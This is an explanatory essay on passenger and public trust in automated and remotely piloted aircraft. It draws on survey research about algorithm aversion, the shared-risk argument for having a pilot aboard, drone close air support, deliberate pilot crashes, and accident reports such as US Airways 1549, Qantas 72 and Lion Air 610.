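The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has estimated that allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect cars, would save hundreds of thousands of extra lives over 30 years. To find out whether people would ride in such cars, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans for the minimum level of safety they would accept from a ride-sharing service. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At the higher safety levels, people were less willing to ride in the self-driving car than with an equally safe human.

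Part of the explanation might be that people compare the car with themselves. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a few terrible drivers can make most people safer than the average. In a second survey, the researchers therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, although half of all drivers can't be in the safest quarter.

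People who thought more highly of their own driving also demanded more of the self-driving car. In the first survey, people who rated themselves at or above the level of a car that avoided 75% of accidents had less than a quarter of everyone else's odds of accepting that car. In the second survey, such people had about half the odds of everyone else. Some of this link may come from the questionnaire, since people gave both answers on a slider from 0 to 100 and some may tend to push sliders to the right.

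The third study tested whether overconfidence causes people to demand safer self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 people that most people wrongly think themselves better than average, with driving as one of the examples. People's ranking of themselves then fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also relaxed their demands on human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

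Overconfidence therefore partly explains why people are fussy about who drives them, but probably not why they are fussier about machines. This matters for aviation, because few passengers believe they could fly the aircraft better than the captain. The survey by Mei and colleagues supports this. People wanted an AI to be safer than about 72% of human drivers before they would travel with it, and they set a slightly higher bar, about 75%, for air traffic control, a job almost none of them could do.

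There are more defensible reasons to want a large safety margin. The average driver includes drunk drivers, and a sober passenger in a taxi has reason to expect better than that. Checking a claim of "10% safer" would take billions of miles of driving, by another RAND estimate, so a cautious person might ask for 50% in the hope of getting at least 10%. Shariff and colleagues also point to betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect. In one experiment they describe, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A flight computer that crashed an aircraft would be a betrayal of this sort, and so would a pilot who crashed one deliberately, as the Germanwings co-pilot did.

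These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally. Choosing 90% instead of 50% on a slider has no consequences for the respondent, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could be very different. In the Kingston survey, most people were open to a pilotless aircraft with a better safety record, but the researchers didn't specify how much better.

### Seeing a machine make a mistake

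People's preference for humans may depend on whether they have watched the machine fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well real business students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model also predicted how well each student had done. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the right answers, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus, a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

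The model beat the humans in all five studies, which had between 206 and 1,036 participants each. Yet people who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers compare this to driving, where people shrug off picking a slow route themselves but many stop trusting a GPS that picks one.

In this paper, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model more often than they chose a human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Many writers cite the earlier paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore ran their own experiments, in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from other people and others that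 it came from an algorithm.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They moved their guesses 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm and 30% of the way towards advice they thought came from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one person would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When people could choose an adviser, 39 of 52 picked the algorithm. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

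The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's answer and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate. *In Praise of Computation*, a more recent paper, reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings split about equally, which is a reason for caution about any general rule. Learning something about the algorithm persuaded many people to choose it, but many others did not change their minds.

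People don't seem to have a fixed dislike of machines. They will often take a machine's advice on calculations, but they lose confidence quickly after seeing it fail. Neither finding applies easily to flying. A bad forecast in these experiments cost participants at most a dollar, and they saw the model make repeated errors, whereas passengers almost never see an autopilot make a mistake.

Passengers do see the news. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the two polls, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Human drivers were involved in nearly all of the roughly 37,000 road deaths in the United States that year, and none of those got comparable attention. One widely reported crash of a pilotless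 airliner would probably reduce trust at least as much.

### Does speed earn trust?

Computers react faster than people, which could reasonably count in their favour. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies, with 1,928 participants, on how people interpret speed. In a typical study, participants read that a colleague or an algorithm had predicted a product's sales, either "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate the prediction was likely to be.

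Slow answers made people look much better and algorithms look slightly worse. In the third study, with 486 participants, the average rating for a human colleague was 4.85 out of 7 after a slow answer and 3.34 after a quick one. For an algorithm, it was 4.69 after a slow answer and 4.91 after a quick one. Participants also rated the algorithm as more accurate overall, which is another reason to doubt that people dislike machines in general.

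The explanation seems to be how difficult people think the task is for a human or an algorithm. Participants took a long pause from either as a sign of effort. But 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a human, so they saw effort as a good sign, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. When the researchers told participants that a prediction was very difficult because there was little information, a slow answer raised confidence whether it came from a human or an algorithm.

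Speed also affected people's choices. In the final study, 200 people chose which of an algorithm's football predictions to bet on for a small bonus, and they chose quick predictions 63.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if speed made no difference. In another study, people who saw a series of slow predictions from the same algorithm thought less of it as the series went on.

Studies of chatbots have had more mixed results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that started to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful, and many of those who waited longer took the pause as a sign that the system was thinking. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent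 Virtual Agents* (2025), by contrast, people who talked with animated characters found the slower ones less competent. Of the 54 participants, 31 liked the character that replied in 1.5 seconds best, and 33 most disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once and sometimes streamed an answer onto the screen as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Slower streaming earned no extra votes, so voters seem to have responded to seeing the answer appear gradually rather than to the length of the wait.

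Perceived difficulty explains some of this, since writing and giving advice may seem harder for a computer than arithmetic. It also suggests that passengers would judge a computer's speed differently depending on the task. Correcting for a gust looks easy for a computer, so they would probably want it done instantly. Choosing where to land with a sick passenger aboard looks hard, so an instant decision might seem careless even if it was right.

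No one's life was at stake in any of these experiments. Efendić and colleagues leave high-stakes situations to future research, and they mention evidence that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Participants also never had to choose between a fast machine and a slower person who cared what happened to those aboard, which is the choice a passenger would face. The best available clue to how passengers would choose is the size of the effects. Quick answers improved people's opinion of an algorithm by 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, while taking the pilot out of the cockpit turned positive ratings into negative ones. Faster reactions alone seem unlikely to make up a difference of that size.

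## Whether it matters that the pilot can die too

A pilot aboard an airliner would die in almost any crash that killed the passengers, and a remote pilot would not. The shared-risk argument for having a pilot aboard starts from this difference and has four steps:

1. A pilot aboard loses everything in a crash, so she has the strongest possible motive to avoid one.
2. Someone with a stronger motive tries harder, and trying harder sometimes prevents a crash.
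3. Passengers can infer her motive without knowing anything about her skill, because she has boarded the same aircraft.
4. A remote pilot has less to lose and software has nothing to lose, so passengers have reason to trust the pilot aboard more.

Much of the reassurance in a pilot sharing the risk comes from how little passengers need to know to understand it. They never see a captain's training record, and few could make sense of a flight computer's test results, but anyone can understand not wanting to die. The captain also sees the weather, the list of known faults and the fuel figures before departure, and she may refuse to go. If she flies, passengers can infer that she thought the flight safe enough for herself.

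A pilot who wants to survive may still be unable to land safely, because motivation doesn't help her see through fog. A remote pilot also has strong motives, such as keeping her licence, staying out of prison and not having to live with having killed 150 people. The fear of death matters only if it makes a pilot try harder than these motives already do. It can also do harm, since very frightened people tend to fix on one problem and miss others. Extra effort seems most likely to help when there is time to use it, as in preparing a flight or in a long emergency once the crew has finished the checklists.

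Software has nothing to lose in a crash, but an autopilot doesn't need a motive to do its job. It can't get bored or cut a corner to get home early, as tired crews sometimes do. The motives that matter are those of the people who wrote, tested and bought the software, who are all on the ground. Whether passengers may reasonably want someone to share their danger, even if it makes them no safer, is a separate, moral question.

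### Air taxis flown from the ground

Chancey and Politowicz's air-taxi experiment is a rough test of the argument, because four of its five arrangements put the human safely on the ground. Paid online workers read about aircraft carrying two to six passengers, with hundreds in the air over one city, and then answered on sliders from 1 to 100. The table gives the average ratings. All three kinds of trust refer to the human in charge.

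| Who is in charge | Intention to fly | Trust in performance | Trust in process | Trust in purpose | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard | 56 | 70 | 64 | 69 | 45 |
| Remote pilot who does all the flying | 47 | 62 | 52 | 59 | 53 |
| Remote pilot with automatic help | 57 | 63 | 56 | 65 | 43 |
| Supervisor of many aircraft | 53 | 66 | 53 | 63 | 51 |
| System manager who only sends information | 49 | 66 | 57 | 65 | 54 |

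With about 40 people in each group, two averages would have to differ by about 15 points to rule out chance, and none of the differences in intention to fly is that large. The mediation analysis gives clearer results. It estimates how much each arrangement lowered intention through each kind of trust, compared with having the pilot aboard. Having a remote pilot do all the flying lowered trust in the pilot's purpose by 9.5 points, and each point of that trust went with 0.73 points of intention. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 6.9 points in intention. The same calculation gives a drop of about 4 points for process and 2 for performance, though the drop for performance could easily be zero.

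Doubts about purpose therefore had the largest effect, as one would expect if shared risk mattered. But if it mattered much, people should have been reluctant to fly under all four arrangements with the human on the ground, because the human is equally safe in each. Instead, they were as ready to fly with a remote pilot who had automatic help as with a pilot aboard, and their intention to fly did not fall steadily as the human did less of the flying. Doubts about purpose made people less willing to fly only when a remote pilot did all the flying. In that arrangement nothing else can fly the aircraft if the radio link fails, so people may have been worrying about the link. The descriptions they read also never mentioned that a pilot aboard could die.

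Other details suggest a general unease with remote piloting. People who read about the remote pilot also doubted why the automation was there, although the pilot was doing everything, and this lowered their intention to fly by another estimated 5.4 points. In their discussion, Chancey and Politowicz attribute the reluctance to fly with a supervisor of many aircraft to doubts about purpose, but in their results they attribute it to doubts about process, meaning how one person would do the job. The coefficients support the results section, so the supervisor's case doesn't help the shared-risk argument.

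### Troops who call in air strikes

Soldiers have depended on remote pilots far more than passengers have. In close air support, aircraft attack enemies who are near friendly troops, and a controller on the ground tells the pilot what to hit. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) surveyed about 450 American controllers, and observers who assist them, between 2014 and early 2015. They asked whether respondents preferred crewed aircraft or armed drones flown by remote pilots.

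In a December 2017 Foreign Affairs article, the political scientists Macdonald and Schneider reported that almost 90% of respondents preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. In interviews, controllers chose one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot in it over ten flown remotely. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that respondents "were looking for pilots with skin in the game". The preference was weaker, at 63%, in scenarios that were very dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops, perhaps because some respondents did not want to risk a crew.

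Pilots flying close air support don't share the danger of their own mistakes with the troops below in quite the way airline pilots share it with passengers. A bomb dropped in the wrong place kills the troops and leaves the pilot unhurt, and the pilot's own danger comes from enemy fire. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) points out that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down a single fixed-wing aircraft on close air support. Howard had directed both crewed aircraft and drones in Iraq. If the pilots were in so little danger, the controllers may have valued something closer to fellowship. Some of them had described remote pilots as gamers drinking coffee far from the battle.

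Danger to the pilot can even leave troops without air support. One controller told Macdonald and Schneider that if aircraft "are afraid, they won't come", while a remote pilot can ignore the danger to the aircraft. An airline pilot who saves herself usually saves her passengers too, but a fighter pilot may save herself by leaving the troops.

Askonas and Howard also compared friendly-fire records. They found one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens for crewed aircraft. But they acknowledge that crewed aircraft flew many more of these missions, so the comparison suggests only that drones were not obviously worse.

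Nine military officers and researchers, several of them drone pilots, wrote a longer rebuttal, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They argue that controllers who distrusted drones would not have used them so heavily. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", or near enough to risk injuring friendly troops, and some were within 25 metres of them. Around Manbij in Syria, drones made about 40% of the coalition's strikes. Across the Middle East and Afghanistan, they had some part in 81% of the US Air Force's strikes, often by finding the target for another aircraft.

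The drone crews attribute this use to what the aircraft can do. The Hellfire missile has a much smaller warhead than the bombs fighters usually carry, and a drone can watch one street for hours, so a drone may be the safer choice when troops are close. A fighter is better for destroying a building. In their view, controllers match the aircraft to the job and do not much care whether the pilot is on board.

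Anderson and colleagues also criticise the sample. Macdonald and Schneider included observers, who are not qualified to direct strikes. They recruited by asking respondents to suggest others, which tends to gather people with similar opinions. Their statistical test, however, assumes a random sample. They did not record who served in special operations units, where experience with drones was concentrated. About half of the Marine controllers were themselves aircrew on crewed aircraft, and might favour those aircraft.

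Their other objection is that the data were old by 2018. The campaign against Islamic State had begun in 2014, and some respondents worked at the Pentagon or in think tanks and were recalling even earlier years. Since 2001, Predator crews had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews received. Controllers who found drones disappointing in those years may have worked with badly trained crews.

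Macdonald and Schneider had replied to Askonas and Howard two months before the drone crews wrote, and their reply addresses some of the same points. They accept that the survey is a snapshot from 2014 and early 2015 and that the sample was not random. They say they wanted to know why controllers held these views, whether or not the views were correct. In their survey, there was no detectable difference in preferences between controllers who had directed armed drones in combat and those who had not. Among controllers with more contact than average with remote pilots, face to face or by phone, the share who preferred drones was twice as high, but this could still be chance (p = 0.11).

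Both sides have a point, because controllers often have to take whichever aircraft is available, so how often they use drones doesn't show how much they like them. Drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region but launched only 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. That could reflect a preference for crewed aircraft, or it could be because fighters carry more bombs. The drone crews have a stake in their reputation, much as the pilots' unions do, but their criticisms of the sample are sound, so the 90% can't stand for American controllers in general. The survey also can't show that controllers preferred crewed aircraft because the pilot was exposed to danger.

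Anderson and colleagues asked to see the questionnaire so that they could repeat the survey. Macdonald and Schneider later published an article on the research, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider is a fellow, says that cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles now dominate battlefields such as Ukraine. The dispute therefore concerns an older kind of drone, though it is the kind most like a remotely piloted airliner.

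### What else changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

A remote pilot differs from a pilot aboard in several ways besides being safe from a crash. Paul Scharre, in *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (Foreign Affairs, 2018), calls the remote pilot's picture of the battlefield a "soda straw" view. The camera shows high-definition video of a small area, and a person in a cockpit can take in the surroundings much faster. A remote airline pilot would also miss the vibration of a failing engine or the smell of smoke unless a sensor picked it up. The radio link could fail or lag, and the pilot might have other aircraft to watch. Any of these limits on the remote pilot's ability could lead a sensible passenger to prefer a pilot aboard, even one who was indifferent to death.

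Researchers could isolate the effect of shared risk by putting someone aboard who can't fly the aircraft but would die in a crash. A flight attendant in an air taxi comes close. For NASA's market study, *The Potential Societal Barriers of Urban Air Mobility* (2018), Shaheen, Cohen and Farrar asked 1,722 people in five US cities about five versions of an air taxi. The table gives the percentage willing to travel in each.

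| | Alone | With people they know | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no crew aboard | 21 | 41 | 22 |
| Automated, flight attendant aboard | 27 | 48 | 27 |
| Remote pilot, no crew aboard | 23 | 43 | 24 |
| Remote pilot, flight attendant aboard | 28 | 52 | 30 |
| Pilot aboard | 52 | 68 | 53 |

Adding a flight attendant raised willingness to fly by 5 to 9 points, though some of that increase may come from people wanting company or help in an emergency. Replacing the automation with a remote pilot raised it by 1 to 4 points, which fits Rice and colleagues' finding that people rated a remote pilot as low as an autopilot. With both a remote pilot and a flight attendant, there was a human in control and a crew member at risk, but only 28% were willing to travel alone. Putting the pilot aboard raised this to 52%.

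People may want the same person to face the danger and hold the controls. The shared-risk argument implies this, because a frightened flight attendant can't do anything about the flight. But putting the pilot aboard also removes the radio link and gives the pilot a full view, so the 24 points don't measure the value of shared risk alone. Shaheen, Cohen and Farrar also warn that respondents may have struggled to imagine the different versions or grown tired of the survey.

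For *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility*, Papenfuss, Stolz and colleagues had 30 people sit in a full-size model of an air taxi at the German Aerospace Center, wearing headsets that showed Hamburg passing below on a ten-minute trip to the airport. Each person took one simulated flight with a flight attendant and one without. On both flights, crew on the ground were in charge and available by voice link. The participants' well-being did not differ detectably between the two flights. In interviews, 16 said that an attendant was unnecessary and four said that one was required. Some compared sharing the cabin with her to standing in a lift with a stranger.

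On the last flight, the control centre told passengers that their landing site had closed and they would have to finish the journey by train. The half who had the attendant with them tended to rate their well-being higher, although this could be chance (p = 0.086). A companion may help most when something goes wrong. But the participants were volunteers who liked aviation, and nearly all of them were comfortable throughout, which left little room for an attendant to help. With 30 people, the study could detect only large effects.

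In a similar study, people did trust air taxis more with a pilot aboard. Janotta and Hogreve (2024), in *Ready for take-off?*, put 261 people through a virtual-reality flight in an air taxi that flew itself, with or without a human pilot supervising from inside. The pilot's effect on trust was small (standardised coefficient 0.20), and it was about the same (0.18) among 341 other people who watched a video of the flight online. In the online group, it was stronger among people who generally avoid risks. Three other passengers sat in the cabin in both versions, so company alone can't explain the effect.

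Papenfuss and colleagues suggest that the supervising pilot helped because that role was more active than the attendant's. Someone who can take over matters more to passengers than someone who can only keep them company, although both could die in a crash. Janotta and Hogreve did not test a remote pilot, so they can't say how much of the extra trust came from the pilot's skill and how much from the pilot being at risk too.

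Pilots are a useful check on passengers' intuitions, since they know more about flying and a mid-air collision would kill them too. *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* (Ryan, 2026) describes a 2022 study of 380 American pilots by Vempati, Woods and Winter. Professional pilots were more willing to share the sky with highly automated air taxis that had a pilot aboard than with ones monitored remotely. This fits the shared-risk argument, since a pilot aboard the other aircraft would also die in a collision. But the reasons the pilots gave were mostly about ability. According to *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace* (Ozyurek, 2026), they doubted remote pilots' qualifications and experience, which made them more open to aircraft that fly themselves.

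Ozyurek then asked 52 student pilots in Michigan how willing they would be to fly a small aircraft in clear weather with large drones in the area. He found no significant difference between remotely piloted and autonomous drones. He calls the result inconclusive because the sample was small, everyone read about the remotely piloted drones first, and both versions kept the drones apart from other aircraft. Neither kind of drone had anyone aboard, so the study did not test the effect of shared risk. Like the market study, it found no sign that a human on the ground matters to people much more than software does.

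### Minds that cannot feel

Only something that can suffer a loss can have a stake, and most people think machines can't suffer one. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on moral choices in driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred a human to decide, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Mediation analysis suggested that this was partly because people see machines as unable to think or feel fully.

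The researchers also tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to advising a human, or by describing them as more able to feel or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove. The advisory role resembles today's cockpit, where the captain makes decisions with recommendations from computers.

These results apply to the parts of a flight that involve moral decisions, such as weighing a sick passenger's chances against the risk of landing on a short runway, rather than to tasks like holding an altitude. Bigman and Gray's explanation also doesn't fully account for attitudes to remote pilots, who can think and feel as fully as any captain. If people objected only to machines' lack of feelings, they should trust a remote pilot much more than software, but in the market study and the experiment by Rice and colleagues they trusted the remote pilot hardly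 any more. Either the remote pilot's disadvantages in ability cancel out the benefit of a human mind, or people want the human to be aboard.

### Pilots who crash on purpose

The shared-risk argument assumes that the pilot wants to live, but the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 did not. The crash, which came up in every one of Stewart and Harris's focus groups, killed all 150 people aboard on 24 March 2015. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2016 that when the captain left the cockpit during the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. For about ten minutes he ignored the captain's attempts to get in and the controllers' calls. On the outbound flight that morning, he had briefly selected the same altitude several times while the captain was out.

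The BEA found that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities. The investigators thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and that German rules left doctors unsure when they could break confidentiality. Fear for a career should help keep a remote pilot careful, but here it seems to have led a dangerous pilot to hide his illness. The reinforced cockpit door, which airlines introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, also kept the captain out.

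Within days of the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant coming in whenever one pilot left. Critics replied that this let more people into the cockpit and kept the door open longer. In 2016 EASA relaxed the advice and let each airline assess the risk, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. US airlines, which had required two people in the cockpit before the crash, kept the requirement. In 2018 the EU adopted rules that require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start work and to give them access to a support programme.

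Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before the Germanwings co-pilot did. Namibian investigators found that in 2013 the captain of LAM Mozambique Flight 470, alone in the cockpit, used the autopilot to fly the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, which killed all 217 people aboard, to a relief co-pilot's control inputs but could not determine his reasons. Egypt's authorities blamed a mechanical fault. In 1982 a mentally ill captain put some of a Japan Airlines jet's engines into reverse just short of the runway in Tokyo, killing 24 people.

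Two more recent crashes can't be counted as deliberate because investigators have not settled what caused them. China Eastern Flight 5735 dived from cruising altitude in March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. Press reports that someone in the cockpit caused the dive relied on unnamed American officials, and Chinese authorities named no cause in their March 2024 update. Air India Flight 171 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, Indian investigators said that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position within about a second of each other. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The investigators did not say who or what moved the switches, or why.

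Deliberate crashes are very rare, but so are the failures that regulators try to rule out. Jet airliners have flown between one and two billion hours since 1982, and investigators attributed three or four of the jet crashes described above to a pilot's own actions. That is a rate of roughly two to four per billion hours, while the catastrophic failure target allows less than one per billion for each kind of equipment failure. The target doesn't apply to pilots, and the rate is uncertain because it is based on so few crashes, but regulators would probably not certify a component with this record. We can't compare this rate with the number of crashes that pilots prevented because they wanted to live, since those flights landed and nobody can count them.

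The Germanwings and Mozambique crashes both happened while one pilot was alone in the cockpit. One-pilot operation would make that normal. The pilot would still share the passengers' risk, but the person best placed to stop a pilot who no longer cared about dying would be gone. Taking the pilot off the aircraft would remove this danger, but a remote pilot, or an attacker who took over the radio link, could crash the aircraft and survive. A pilot aboard can kill the passengers only by dying with them, which deters almost anyone who just has a grudge or wants money.

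## What accident reports show about pilots and software in novel conditions

A pilot's wish to survive helps only if she can work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Many people want a pilot aboard because they expect her to cope with novel conditions. Accident reports are the closest thing to a test of that expectation, because investigators reconstruct, almost second by second, what the crew and the computers did. The table lists six closely investigated accidents.

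| Accident | What went wrong | Time from the first sign of trouble | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen (2002) | Two aircraft were about to collide | 50 seconds to the collision | 71 |
| Qantas 72 (2008) | A data unit sent false readings to the flight computers | 2 minutes to the first dive | 0 |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Geese wrecked both engines | 3½ minutes to the river | 0 |
| Air France 447 (2009) | Ice blocked the airspeed sensors | 4 minutes 23 seconds to the sea | 228 |
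| Lion Air 610 (2018) | Software pushed the nose down because of one bad sensor | 11 minutes to the sea | 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 (2019) | The same software did the same thing | 6 minutes to the ground | 157 |

### Thirty-five seconds over New York

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew through a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Each engine took in at least two birds of about 8 pounds, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Regulators required engines of this size to withstand one 2½-pound bird in the core, the inner part where the fuel burns.

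The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls 12 seconds after the strike, and five seconds later he asked the first officer to start the checklist for losing both engines. Airbus had written the three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time, and the crew got through about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, but this couldn't work because the engines had never stopped burning fuel. Neither pilot could have known that the damage was mechanical, because no commercial engine had sensors that could identify the kind of damage. The US Navy and NASA had both dropped research on such systems for lack of funding.

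To find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway, the NTSB had pilots fly the emergency in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The pilots knew what was coming and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed safely in eight of 15 usable runs, succeeding in five of seven attempts at one LaGuardia runway, two of six at another, and one of two at Teterboro, New Jersey. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and choose what to do, and the attempt failed.

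These simulator results are the best evidence that faster reactions could have mattered. A computer can calculate the gliding distance to every nearby runway in a fraction of a second, so it could have begun the turn while the crew was still assessing the situation. But the simulator pilots knew that the engines would not recover, which nobody knew during the actual flight. Part of the 35 seconds is spent finding out how serious the failure is, and a faster processor would not make that information available sooner.

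A computer could therefore have turned back at once only by assuming the worst. Even with an immediate turn, 7 of the 15 simulated attempts failed, and a real failure would have brought the aircraft down in a crowded city. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice". He landed on the Hudson River instead, and all 155 people aboard survived, five of them with serious injuries. The NTSB concluded that the river gave them the best chance of survival. The agency tested the delay only once, though, so we can't tell from these runs whether a system that needed 5 or 10 seconds would usually have reached the runway.

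Software contributed to the good outcome too. Right after the bird strike, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. The crew never reached that step in the checklist, so pilots following the list in order would not have started the unit. Its power kept the fly-by-wire computers in the mode that protects against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The crew needed that protection because their speed at times fell below the recommended minimum during the glide.

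### Software that acted on false readings

Three months earlier, on Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth, the software had caused the emergency. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces it to a rare combination of two faults. One of the Airbus A330's three data units, which supply readings such as airspeed and altitude, began sending brief false values to the flight control computers. Some of these values were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

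The computers compared three readings to catch this kind of fault. If one of the two readings they normally used strayed from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked except that another spike arriving 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Two minutes after the spikes began, one got through and the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

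The crew brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet, dealt with a stream of mostly false warnings and landed at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast, 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate. But it thought the software flaw was very unlikely to have led to anything worse, so the pilots probably didn't save the aircraft from crashing. Their main contribution was deciding to land early because people were badly hurt and the computers might pitch the nose down again. The autopilot had disconnected as soon as the trouble began, so a pilotless aircraft would have needed some other way to keep flying.

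The computers' speed was a disadvantage here because they acted on a false reading before anyone could stop them. Peer reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the software flaw, and the accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the calculation, protecting every aircraft that uses the new version. An airline can't pass on one crew's experience to other pilots nearly as reliably. The ATSB never established what set off the spikes, though one possibility was a high-energy particle hitting a chip. A similar risk led Airbus to recall A320 software in 2025.

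Boeing's 737 MAX had much weaker protection against a bad sensor. Its larger engines made it tend to pitch up in some rare conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack grew too steep. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any one flight. Albright (2019) explains in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that Boeing assumed pilots would treat a malfunction like any other fault in the trim, the adjustment of the tail that keeps the nose where the pilot wants it. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training.

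In October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted one of these aircraft with a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the crew regained control with help from a third Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat. They cut off the electric trim and used a hand wheel instead. AirInsight quotes the investigators' finding that this crew "eventually" recognised what the trim was doing, so it took them some time too.

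The pilots then continued to Jakarta and did not fully report the problems, so the mechanics there had no reason to look for the real fault. The next morning, two other pilots took off in the same aircraft, as Flight 610, with the fault still unrepaired.

On that flight the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not deal with the trim, while controllers kept giving him new headings. Meanwhile, MCAS pushed the nose down about 20 times in five minutes, and each time the captain raised it again with a switch on his control column. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch too briefly to counter MCAS. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute later.

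Soon after the Lion Air JT610 crash, retired NTSB investigator Roger Cox wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not (Fortune, 2018). Part of the answer is probably that the first crew had a third pilot, who wasn't flying and could notice what the others were too busy to see. Another part is how little the pilots knew about Boeing's MCAS software. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for them to respond properly.

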